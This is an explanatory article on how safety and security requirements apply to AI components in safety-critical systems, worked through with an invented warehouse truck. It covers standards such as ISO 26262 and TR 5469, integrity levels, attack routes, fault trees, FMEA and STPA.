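# Security responsibilities of AI components in safety-critical systems

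## AI models as parts of safety-critical systems

A safety-critical system is one that can injure people or damage property when it goes wrong, such as a car, an infusion pump or a chemical plant. Manufacturers now build trained models into such systems to recognise people, estimate a position or recommend a setting. An AI component consists of the trained model and the software that prepares its inputs and passes on its outputs. When a machine relies on this component to avoid harm, anyone able to disturb the component may be able to cause harm. The people who build and run the machine then have a security obligation, a duty to keep the component's behaviour acceptable when someone deliberately tries to disturb it.

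Take an invented example, a driverless truck that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also work on foot. Six of its parts bear on safety:

- The camera model takes images from a forward-facing camera and produces a list of the people in view, with a position and a confidence score for each.
- The laser scanner measures the distance to whatever its beam hits. It contains no trained model and cannot tell a person from a pallet.
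- The positioning model estimates where the truck is on the warehouse map, using wheel rotation and the same camera images.
- The route planner combines the position, the list of people and the scanner's distances, and chooses a path and a speed.
- The brake controller brakes when the planner asks for it. It also brakes without the planner if the scanner registers an object inside a set stopping zone.
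- The remote update service delivers new weights, new software and new settings, including the size of the scanner's stopping zone.

Several companies may supply these parts, and no single part keeps people safe by itself. The truck is therefore a composite system, a system whose safe behaviour results from several interacting components.

### The same weights with and without a safety duty

Suppose the supplier of the camera model also sells it, with identical weights, to a photo archive that uses it to tag pictures containing people. If the model misses a person in an archive photo, a search leaves out one picture, but if it misses a person in the warehouse, the truck may not slow down. The consequences differ only because different systems rely on the model's output.

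The duty can also come to apply to a model that no one has changed. If the truck's supplier began training its next detector on the archive's tags, a wrong tag could cause a collision, and the archive's staff might never learn that the tags were being used this way.

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) states that safety is largely meaningful only in the context of a system, although engineers can measure component properties that affect it, such as sensor accuracy. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) makes the same distinction between component and system in *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800. The document applies wherever engineers can foreseeably allocate safety requirements to the AI, either because the AI performs the function itself or because it acts as a safety mechanism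 for something else. It leaves hazard analysis to the engineers of the whole vehicle.

The truck's engineers still need to test the camera model to learn how often it misses people. But *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) cautions that analyzing an AI component in isolation can overlook risks that arise from its interaction with the rest of the system. The camera model's miss rate, for example, does not show whether the scanner would have detected the people it missed.

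### Hazards, faults and dependencies

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions. One hazard for the truck is moving towards a person too fast to stop in time. It remains a hazard even if the person happens to step aside.

The classical terms for how a system gets into such a state come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the wrong service that others then receive. For example, the camera model's training images might contain many people in dark coats whom nobody labelled as people. That fault lies dormant until someone in a dark coat walks into an aisle. The model then computes too low a score for that person (the error) and leaves them off its list (the failure). For the planner, the incomplete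 list is an external fault. Many errors do not cause failures, because a score that is too low may still clear the threshold, or the next image may correct it.

Attacks fit into the same scheme. Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault, and a vulnerability as an internal fault that lets an external fault do damage. In one of their examples, a person heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer until memory errors break the software's security. They note that an intrusion closely resembles a physical disturbance that gets in through missing shielding. The scheme is useful to engineers because the same chain of cause and effect can describe both the careless labelling of the dark coats and a deliberate corruption of those labels.

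The relation to look for between components is dependency, which means that one component can fail because another has failed. A component can use another's output without depending on it. The truck's event log stores every list of people that the camera model produces, but a wrong list does not make the log fail, since its job is to store whatever arrives. The planner does depend on the list. Avižienis and colleagues treat dependence as a matter of degree, from total dependence to complete independence, and define trust as accepted dependence. This acceptance can be "unthinking", so if the planner cannot cope with a person missing from the list, its designers have trusted the camera model even if they never decided to.

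An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). Functions without an ASIL are marked QM, for "quality management". An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) describe it in terms of claims about the system, justified by an argument based on evidence. A claim for the truck might be that it stops before reaching a person standing in an aisle, and the evidence might include braking tests and an analysis of the scanner. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the top claim holds only within a defined scope of operation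 and must hold for the system's whole life, so the truck's top claim must still hold after an update.

### Accidents and attacks

Safety concerns harm from accidents, and security concerns harm from deliberate acts. *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016) instead distinguishes them by direction: safety protects the environment from the system, and security protects the system from the environment. The two distinctions mostly agree. The case of interest for the truck involves both safety and security, because in an attack that makes it hit someone, the environment acts on the system and the system then acts on the environment.

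*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) notes that the loss of a security property can lead to abnormal behaviour and damage to the surroundings, but does not always do so. For example, stealing a copy of the camera model's weights breaches its security but does not immediately endanger anyone in the warehouse.

Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, an essay on the Chinese habit of using one word for both safety and security, shows why the distinction is worth keeping even where the two overlap. Zhao imagines an assurance case which claims that an automated vehicle has a countermeasure for every hazardous scenario its engineers identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on remote updates and installs software that changes a perception threshold. This is a security threat, but it defeats the safety claim. Reviewers who don't separate safety from security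 may recheck the list of hazardous scenarios, find it complete, and never ask for evidence about the signature check.

Deliberate acts also undermine the arithmetic of safety. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the camera model misses one person in 1,000 and the scanner misses one in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both occur together for one person in ten million:

P(both miss) = 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

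The general formula is P(camera misses) × P(scanner misses, given that the camera has missed). The second factor can be set to 1/10,000 only if the two failures are independent. Suppose an attacker sends the truck one forged update that stops the camera model from detecting people and shrinks the scanner's stopping zone to nothing. If the camera model then misses someone, the scanner almost certainly won't protect them either. The camera model's previous miss rate no longer applies, because it was an average over ordinary working days and didn't account for attacks. The remaining uncertainty is whether anyone will mount the attack and succeed, and that probability can't be estimated from records of worn-out parts.

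Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) describe the same effect in general terms in *Security-Informed Safety*. The hazards stay the same, but judgements about how likely they are to lead to an accident may change, and security considerations are likely to challenge the independence of safety barriers. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) still found no technique for bringing security into quantitative safety arguments, which rest on the probability of faults. Security engineers usually rate how feasible an attack is, which helps set priorities but does not give a frequency to multiply by the scanner's failure rate.

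An analysis of a real vehicle supports the worry about a second sensor. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher examined the data flows of a research vehicle with machine-learned object detection. For each connection, they asked what would happen if the data were wrong and whether an attacker could make them wrong. They assumed attackers with expert knowledge, because anyone can buy a vehicle and practise on it. False data sent to the planner that sets the target speed could make the vehicle hit obstacles its laser sensor had already detected, or trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction. The vehicle was not developed to automotive standards, so a production design might hold up better. But its layout is a common-sense one, and the invented truck shares part of it. The truck's direct line from scanner to brake controller prevents the first attack only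 as long as nobody tampers with the stopping zone.

### Where an attacker can reach the component

An attacker has six broad routes to an AI component.

| Route | What the attacker changes | Possible effect in the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The images or labels from which the model learns | The camera model overlooks one kind of work jacket |
| Weights | The stored numbers that fix the model's behaviour | Detection worsens although the software looks unchanged |
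| Inputs | The scene, or the sensor's signal, during use | A bright light or a printed pattern hides a person |
| Supporting software | The code that prepares images and applies thresholds | A raised threshold discards correct detections |
| Update channel | The package that the update service delivers | A forged model reaches every truck in the fleet |
| Outputs in transit | The messages between the model and the planner | The planner receives an empty list of people |

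Only three of these routes (training data, weights and inputs) work through the model's learned behaviour. The other three would exist even if a conventional program did the detecting, and they may be easier to exploit. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots and vehicles. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, likewise treats safety and security as depending mainly on how developers embed the component, and its measures include classic IT security.

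The attack routes also differ in timing. Someone who corrupts training data acts months before the truck reaches the warehouse, and the company that will operate the truck cannot see it happen. Bloomfield and colleagues point to a related step in the supply chain, where evaluators examine one specimen of a device and the buyer has to trust that the delivered device is equivalent. They add that a development tool could insert malicious code or deliberately omit findings from its report.

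Accidents can happen in some of the same ways as attacks. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment that runs physical plant. The risks listed in the guidance include models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes, and both can occur without an attacker.

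### What the main standards cover

ISO 26262 addresses hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles malfunction. ISO 21448 addresses risks that arise without a malfunction, when a function performs too poorly for the situation or a user misuses it in a foreseeable way. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles from first concept to decommissioning. ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Because AI applications vary so widely, it concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for each project instead of prescribing detailed requirements. In industry, IEC 61508, from which ISO 26262 is derived, covers the functional safety of electrical and programmable systems. IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial automation, with parts for plant owners, integrators and product suppliers. A table in Zhao compares the scopes of most of these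 standards. The standards keep changing, and ISO has listed the vocabulary part of ISO 26262 for revision since July 2024.

A missed person can fall under any of them, depending on the cause. A corrupted memory chip in the camera's computer is a matter for functional safety. Low sun through the loading door, which the model never learned to handle, is the kind of insufficiency ISO 21448 describes. A forged update is a matter for cybersecurity. The warehouse truck is not a road vehicle, so IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 fit it more closely, but the road-vehicle documents are also useful because ISO/PAS 8800 deals with trained models directly. Its introduction presents it as an extension of the two safety standards and does not mention ISO/SAE 21434. An engineer who wants security requirements for an AI component therefore has to combine the safety and cybersecurity guidance.

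### Security-informed safety

According to Avižienis and colleagues, specialists in dependable computing long considered only faults without malice, while security specialists concentrated on keeping information confidential. A joint committee began work on common concepts in 1980, and a 1992 book that grew out of this work added security and malicious faults to the scheme. Practice changed more slowly, and safety and security kept separate regulations, standards and engineering cultures. Safety engineers could assume that attackers couldn't reach their systems because the systems used purpose-built hardware and software or had no connection to the outside world.

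By 2013 Bloomfield and colleagues considered that assumption untenable, because safety systems ran on commodity equipment, used standard network protocols, and were often not actually isolated from other networks. Under the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe", they proposed security-informed safety, which examines each claim in an existing safety case to see what changes when someone is trying to make it false. Netkachova and Bloomfield later reported that a significant portion of a safety case has to change. They cited the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which intruders disconnected 30 substations and cut off power to 80,000 customers. In 2018 the British standards body BSI published PAS 11281, a code of practice for connected vehicles on the impact of security on safety. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher thought industry would find it challenging.

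The disciplines have only partly rejoined. According to *Secure by design through integrated security, safety and human factors* (2026), they still often apply their methods independently and discover conflicts between their requirements late. Some of these conflicts are real, and no change in terminology will remove them. For example, strong authentication can delay an urgent safety action, and remote access for maintenance gives an attacker another way in. Netkachova and Bloomfield observe that a system that halts whenever something looks wrong is easy to put out of service, so an attacker who cannot make the truck hit anyone may still be able to stop work in the warehouse.

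One objection to the slogan itself is the view, mentioned in a blog post from Imperial College London, that engineers can use insecure components without making a system unsafe, provided they limit what those components can affect. This seems right for individual components. If the scanner can stop the truck whatever the camera model reports, and nobody can reach the scanner's settings through the camera model, then a compromised camera model may be no more than a nuisance. The slogan holds better for the truck as a whole, because the parts that constrain the others must themselves be secure.

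## Deciding whether safety depends on the AI component

How well a component must withstand attack depends on what could happen to people if it failed. To find out, engineers list the hazards of the whole system, check whether a wrong, late or missing model output could contribute to each one, and then grade the component.

### From hazards to model outputs

The list should start from the system, because developers who start from the model tend to find only the failures they already measure. A team that tracks how often the camera model misses people will think of the truck hitting someone, but it may not think of a load sliding off when the model falsely detects a person and the truck brakes hard. The table covers three hazards of the invented truck.

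| Hazard | Wrong output | Late output | Missing output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving towards a person too fast to stop | The camera model leaves the person off its list | The list gives the person's position a second ago | The planner treats a missing list as an empty aisle |
| Braking so hard that the load falls on someone | The camera model reports a person who isn't there | A person appears on the list only when hard braking is the last option | The planner makes an emergency stop whenever no list arrives |
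| Driving off the edge of the loading dock | The positioning model places the truck metres away from the edge | The estimate lags behind the truck as it turns | The planner carries on from the last known position |

The last column depends on the planner as much as on the model. If the planner takes a missing list to mean that nobody is there, the truck may hit someone, and if it responds with an emergency stop, the load may fall. A gradual stop reduces both risks, but somebody has to specify it.

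At this stage, the engineers should assess the camera model as if the truck had no laser scanner. Otherwise they might decide that the camera model is unimportant because the scanner will stop the truck, and later that the scanner is unimportant because the camera model slows the truck first. ISO 26262 likewise has engineers assess hazards as if the system's own safety mechanisms were absent.

Safety can also depend on a model because designers have removed the alternative. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer et al., 2025) describes an electric motor controller in which a neural network estimates the rotor's position from currents and voltages. The network replaces a physical sensor, which saves cost and space. If the network only double-checked a sensor, the controller could run without it for a while, but this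 design has no sensor reading to fall back on.

Sometimes engineers can remove the hazard instead of grading the model. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469, repeats the order of preference in IEC 61508: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. With a fence between the trucks and the people on foot, most of the safety function would no longer depend on the camera model.

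### Severity, exposure and controllability

For road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists the classes as follows.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | – | Controllable in general |
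| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is the probability of being in a situation where a failure would be dangerous, not how often the component fails. Controllability describes how well the driver or others involved could still prevent the harm, and a higher number means they have less chance of preventing it.

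ISO 26262 combines the ratings in a table, and adding the class numbers gives the same results. A total of 6 or less gives QM, 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Events with a severity or controllability of 0 get no ASIL. Of the 36 remaining combinations, 18 are rated QM and only one is rated ASIL D.

If the warehouse truck were a road vehicle, hitting a person might rate S3, because the truck is heavy, and E4, because people walk the aisles on every shift. If people could rarely get out of the way, a C3 rating would bring the total to 10, which is ASIL D. The result would drop to ASIL C if they usually could, because that would rate C2. These ratings are invented, but they show that one judgement about human behaviour can change the ASIL.

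Engineers assign an ASIL to a hazardous event, and a component inherits that ASIL through the safety requirements they allocate to it. According to Scholz and colleagues, higher ASILs come with numerical limits on hardware failure rates. ISO 26262 sets no target failure rate for software but prescribes methods such as coding guidelines, static analysis and fault injection. These methods suit the code that runs a model better than the model itself, which may fail because its training data were inadequate.

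### A QM rating that leaves a risk to assess

Abbaspour and colleagues argue that a component rated QM can still affect safety. Their example is a hands-off driving function, which steers the car on suitable motorways while the driver remains responsible. A perception model helps to judge whether the car is on a permitted road. In their scenario, the car is on a similar-looking road close to a motorway, and the system wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers the function and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong trajectory, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

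The authors rate unintended activation near a motorway S2, E2 and C2. These ratings add up to 6, which gives QM. They find that ISO 21448 still requires a residual-risk assessment for this scenario, because its severity and controllability are both above zero.

Both results follow from the rules because the ratings serve different purposes. An ASIL concerns malfunctions, which have few chances to cause harm if the dangerous situation is rare, so low exposure lowers the ASIL. ISO 21448 concerns hazards that can arise without a malfunction. The perception model may run exactly as its developers built it and still confuse the two roads whenever a car passes that spot. ISO 21448 therefore uses acceptance criteria instead of ASILs, as Scholz and colleagues note. The rarity of the situation matters only later, when engineers estimate how often harm would occur and compare the result with a criterion.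 Abbaspour and colleagues mention a criterion of at most one undesired event per million kilometres.

The example is limited evidence. Its authors work for Qualcomm, a chip supplier, and the ratings are their own. They also assume, for the sake of discussion, that the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, then derive requirements for the model. So the example shows that a QM rating does not end the analysis, but not that the function is too dangerous to sell. The paper is also inconsistent about what triggers the assessment. In one place it requires either severity or controllability to be above zero, and elsewhere it requires both. This makes no difference here, but it would for an event that nobody can control and that injures nobody.

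### Rare situations and deliberate attacks

Engineers estimate exposure from ordinary use. If an attacker alters the car's stored map so that many ordinary roads count as motorways, the car may offer hands-off driving on unsuitable roads every day, and E2 would underestimate the exposure. With E4 the total is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, and the same table gives ASIL B.

This recalculation is an illustration, not a rule of ISO 26262. The E4 rating would be fair only after the attack had succeeded, and security engineers rate the feasibility of attacks separately. Developing the function to ASIL B also wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from altering the map, because the ASIL methods target hardware faults and design mistakes.

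The exercise is still worth doing, because it shows which grades are low mainly because the hazardous situation is rare. For an event with S3 and C3, moving from E1 to E4 raises the grade from ASIL A to ASIL D. In the warehouse, people might almost never enter the trucks' fast lane because a locked gate keeps them out. If someone can unlock that gate over the network, the low exposure rating depends on the gate's security. The models that work in the fast lane then belong in the threat analysis, whatever their safety grade.

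### Assumptions about human response

The controllability rating can be just as fragile. In the hands-off example, the hazard analysis also justifies the QM rating on the grounds that the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is safe. But Abbaspour and colleagues themselves point out that drivers may not know which conditions the function needs. If a driver with both hands off the wheel could not recover in time, C3 would be the better rating, which would move the function from QM to ASIL A even without an attacker.

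Such an assumption failed with Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional flight-control software on the 737 MAX with no trained model. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. False sensor readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

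The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the original rating in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had classed unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It assumed pilots would recognise the movement and counter it promptly with familiar controls. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the false sensor reading behind it. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about disagreeing speed and altitude readings, so the crews had several problems to interpret at once.

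The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one failed sensor could cause that result.

Anyone who rates controllability should therefore test how people respond when the original fault is present, along with every other alarm it sets off. For the truck, those people are the workers on foot. After months of seeing the truck stop for them, they may no longer look up when it approaches, so a rating that assumes they will step aside when the camera model fails may be wrong.

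### Usage levels for AI

TR 5469 classifies AI by how closely it is involved in a safety function, which is a function intended to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. An ASIL does not indicate the AI's role, and industrial plant does not use ASILs at all. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report's six usage levels are listed below with invented examples from the truck. The letters run in the opposite direction to the ASILs, so usage level D is the least critical.

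| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in a safety-relevant system, where it can make automated decisions | The camera model triggers the emergency stop |
| A2 | Works in a safety-relevant system but makes no automated decisions | A model warns technicians that the scanner lens is dirty |
| B1 | Helps only in development; the resulting function can decide automatically | A training tool produces the braking rule |
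| B2 | Helps only in development; the resulting function makes no automated decisions | A tool helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | The camera model slows the truck, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because engineers have segregated it and controlled its behaviour | A model on a separate computer counts pallets |

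The camera model appears twice because its level depends on the rest of the truck. Suppose the brakes respond after t = 0.2 seconds and then slow the truck at a = 1.5 metres per second squared. At speed v, the stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

The truck needs 3.6 metres to stop from 3 metres per second, and just over 1 metre from 1.5 metres per second. If the scanner's stopping zone reaches 2 metres ahead, the scanner can protect a standing person only if something else has already slowed the truck. If the camera model does the slowing, it is part of the safety function and belongs at A1. If the zone reaches 4 metres, level C becomes defensible. These figures are invented, but a real team could settle the question with the same calculation.

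The level also determines which rules can apply. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology fully under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and there are no known adequate methods for Class III. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III. There is no accepted way to use a Class III model at any level from A1 to C, but existing methods suffice for every class at level D. Level D even permits a model that keeps learning during operation. A supplier who wants to use a neural network therefore has a strong incentive to argue for level D, so reviewers should examine that claim closely.

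ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to the 2024 report, is still a draft. Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN. The scope listed by BSI includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* contains examples, and its comment period closed in April 2026. When the consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026) announced a webinar on the draft in June, it warned that the content might still change. Until the specification is final, engineers who assign a usage level should record that they took it from the 2024 report.

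### A hydrogen forecaster at level D

In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) apply the levels to a design. Their system would help operators who refuel ships with compressed hydrogen, which can ignite at concentrations from 4% in air. When sensors detect a leak, seven small neural networks use the first ten seconds of readings to estimate how fast the gas is escaping. A second model then forecasts how the gas will spread and estimates how uncertain the forecast is. If the concentration is approaching the flammable limit, the display shows recommended measures, such as slower refuelling or more ventilation, and the operator decides what to do.

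A conventional emergency shutdown system works independently of the forecaster. It closes the valves when the sensors detect a flammable concentration, regardless of the forecast or the operator's decision. The authors assign the forecaster to level D because of this separation. The forecaster receives copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings, so a faulty sensor could give both systems false readings, but the forecaster cannot block a shutdown.

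The forecasts need such a backstop. The data came from only 32 tests, 22 physical experiments and 10 simulations, in a channel 5.8 metres long. With the estimated leak rate, the average error in the predicted concentration was about 2.5 percentage points, more than half the 4% limit. Many readings were well above the limit, so errors close to it may be smaller. More seriously, the networks severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, so the forecasts understate the danger most when the leak is worst. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge this, describe the work as a proof of concept, and conclude that the system must remain advisory.

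Even so, level D is debatable, and level C seems to fit better. TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes the demand rate, which is how often a safety system has to act. The forecaster is meant to help operators act early enough to avoid an emergency shutdown, and preventing shutdowns lowers that rate. The paper presents level D as its interpretation of TR 5469.

The demand rate matters because of a simple relation:

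accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the shutdown fails on demand

Suppose the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands. With two demands a year, an accident would happen about once every 500 years on average. If operators trust forecasts that are too low and leave the ventilation off, demands might rise to ten a year. An accident would then happen about once every 100 years, even though the shutdown system is as reliable as before. An attacker who can make the forecasts too low could cause the same increase without touching the shutdown system.

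### When advice stops being advisory

Flehmig and colleagues argue that uncertain forecasts add no risk, because the shutdown system remains in place and operators should lean towards acting when in doubt. This holds as long as operators respond at least as early as they would have without the forecasts. They may do so in the first week, while they still check the display against the raw sensor readings. After a year of good forecasts, they may look only at the display. Management may then make the plant depend on the software, without any change to the software itself, by assigning one operator to two refuelling stations or rewriting the instructions so that ventilation starts when the forecast reaches a certain level.

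The usage level should change with the AI component's role. Level C covers AI whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. If the plant starts to assume fewer shutdown demands in its risk calculation because of the forecaster, a forecaster failure makes that calculation wrong, and A2 becomes the more accurate level. Whether the forecaster would then legally count as a "safety component" is a separate question.

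Safety can come to depend on an AI component sooner when no independent safeguard backs up its advice. If a model recommends a dose for an infusion pump and a nurse confirms it, the nurse's judgement may be the only safeguard. It protects the patient only if the nurse has the time and information to notice a wrong dose. A nurse who confirms 200 recommendations in a shift and rejects none may be working with an excellent model, or may have stopped checking. Including a few deliberately wrong recommendations in a training session can help show which is true.

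Plant owners can test the hydrogen forecaster in a similar way by switching off its display during an exercise and giving the operators only the sensor readings. If the operators start the ventilation later than crews did before the forecaster was installed, level D no longer describes how the plant uses the forecaster.

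## Tracing how one component's failure reaches the rest

If the camera model leaves a person off its list, an injury follows only if the planner also keeps the truck's speed and the scanner then fails to stop the truck in time. Once engineers know that safety depends on a model, they need to trace each path by which its failures reach the wheels and find where something could stop them.

### Drawing the dependency graph

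In a dependency graph, each component is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that a failure of the first can make the second fail. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) presents one for a self-driving car and deliberately omits arrows where one component merely uses another. By that rule, the truck's camera model has an arrow to the planner but none to the event log.

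A team can start from its data-flow diagram, which shows the messages components exchange, and delete the arrows that no failure travels along. It also has to add arrows for failures that spread without a message.

| Arrow in the truck's graph | How the failure passes on | In a typical data-flow diagram? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera model to planner | A person is missing from the list, so the planner keeps its speed | Yes |
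| Battery to scanner and computer | A dip in voltage restarts both | No |
| Clock to planner | The planner's clock runs behind, so an old list looks fresh | No |
| Warehouse map to positioning model and planner | The stored map shows a rack that someone has moved | Sometimes |
| Shift supervisor to map | The supervisor forgets to mark a new walkway | No |

Some modelling tools can already represent failures that spread by paths other than data flows. *ALFRED* (2021) uses a failure dependency to link a software function to the processor and memory it needs, though no information flows between them. The architecture language used in *The ADAPT Tool* (2008) lets an error pass between a program and the hardware that runs it, as well as between two components that exchange data.

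Missing arrows in a failure graph are hard to notice. Bansal and colleagues treat lane detection and obstacle detection as separate branches with no path between them, but in their simulated car a single network produces both outputs from the same camera images and laser data. They assume in their experiments that every sensor works, so no sensor failure affects both branches. In a real car, a blinded camera could spoil both outputs, so the graph would need a node for the camera with an arrow to each.

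Two arrows into the planner also don't show whether either failure is enough to affect it or whether both must occur. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) points out that, for AI systems that combine several capabilities, a graph of pairwise arrows needs extra nodes to express "both needed". The fault trees described below have gates for this purpose.

### From the component upward

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts take one component at a time, list the ways it can fail and trace each failure to its effect on the system. A few lines for the truck might read as follows.

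| Failure mode | Next effect | Effect on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Camera model leaves a person off the list | Planner keeps its speed | Only the scanner can still stop the truck |
| Camera model reports a person who isn't there | Planner brakes hard | The load may slide off |
| Positioning model jumps two metres sideways | Planner applies the next aisle's speed limit | The truck may drive too fast where people walk |
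| Scanner registers nothing | Brake controller waits for the planner | Only the planner can still stop the truck |

FMEA is good at finding single failures with serious effects but weaker at finding dangerous combinations of failures. The first and last lines of the table each rely on the component that fails in the other, which a team filling in the table line by line can easily overlook.

A learned model's failures are also harder to enumerate. "Leaves a person off the list" is one line in the table, but it covers misses caused by dark coats, crouching postures, low sun and a printed pattern that an attacker has stuck to a wall. For a conventional component, engineers can work through the specification and ask how the component could violate each item. The camera model has no complete specification of what a person looks like, so the team can only group the misses it has seen or imagined.

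No one can write down how a fault in the image changes the list that the camera model produces. *ArChes* (2021) generates fault trees from industrial control diagrams by applying a rule to each type of function block. Where a block has no rule, the method has to assume the worst case. For the camera model, this would mean assuming that any disturbance of the image could produce any wrong list. That assumption is safe but crude, because it treats a speck of dust the same as a covered lens.

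### From the hazard downward

Fault tree analysis starts from a hazard, the "top event", and works down through AND and OR gates to basic events that need no further explanation. Suppose the truck is driving at full speed down a main aisle with a person standing ahead, and the scanner's stopping zone is long enough to protect that person. The basic events are:

- B: the brakes do not respond.
- C: the camera model leaves the person off the list.
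- L: the list arrives too late.
- S: the scanner does not register the person.
- Z: someone has set the stopping zone too short.

The truck fails to stop in time if

B or ((C or L) and (S or Z))

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has five: {B}, {C, S}, {C, Z}, {L, S} and {L, Z}. Engineers look at the shortest sets first, because the event in a one-member set causes the top event by itself. Here only brake failure, {B}, does so. If the team adds a forged update, U, that disables detection and shortens the stopping zone, U appears on both sides of the AND gate and {U} becomes a second one-member set.

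Such repeated events also make a tree's probability harder to calculate. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) describes independence between basic events as a standard assumption, since the gates should capture every dependency. But the quick way to calculate a tree, gate by gate from the bottom, also requires the branches to be independent, and *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) shows that they generally aren't when they share an event. Suppose U has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and nothing else goes wrong. The quick method multiplies the probabilities on the two sides of the AND gate and gives 1 in 1,000,000, but the correct answer is 1 in 1,000. The remedy in *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) is to calculate the tree once with the forged update and once without it, weight each result by the probability of that case, and add the two.

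With a learned model, even event C is hard to define. A fault tree needs an event that either happens or doesn't, but the camera model may miss someone in three images and find them in the fourth. Dynamic fault trees can represent the order of events, but a brief missed detection is a transient fault, and *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) left a more rigorous treatment of transient faults to future work. The probability of C is also hard to estimate, since a miss rate measured in daylight may be far too low for the night shift.

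### Accidents in which no part has failed

FMEA and fault trees both assume that accidents come from component failures, an assumption that Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long criticised. Her alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates it with a spacecraft lander. The legs vibrate as they unfold, the computer receives a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air, and it switches off the thrusters. The lander crashes although no component has failed.

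The method has four steps, which Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out for people working on real projects. On the truck they go like this:

1. Define the purpose. The loss to prevent is an injury, and the hazard is moving towards a person too fast to stop.
2. Model the control structure. The planner commands the brake controller, the camera model and scanner supply feedback, and the shift supervisor sets speed limits on the map.
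3. Identify unsafe control actions. The planner might not request braking when someone is in the way, might request it too late, might release the brakes too soon, or might brake hard when nobody is there and throw off the load.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action could occur.

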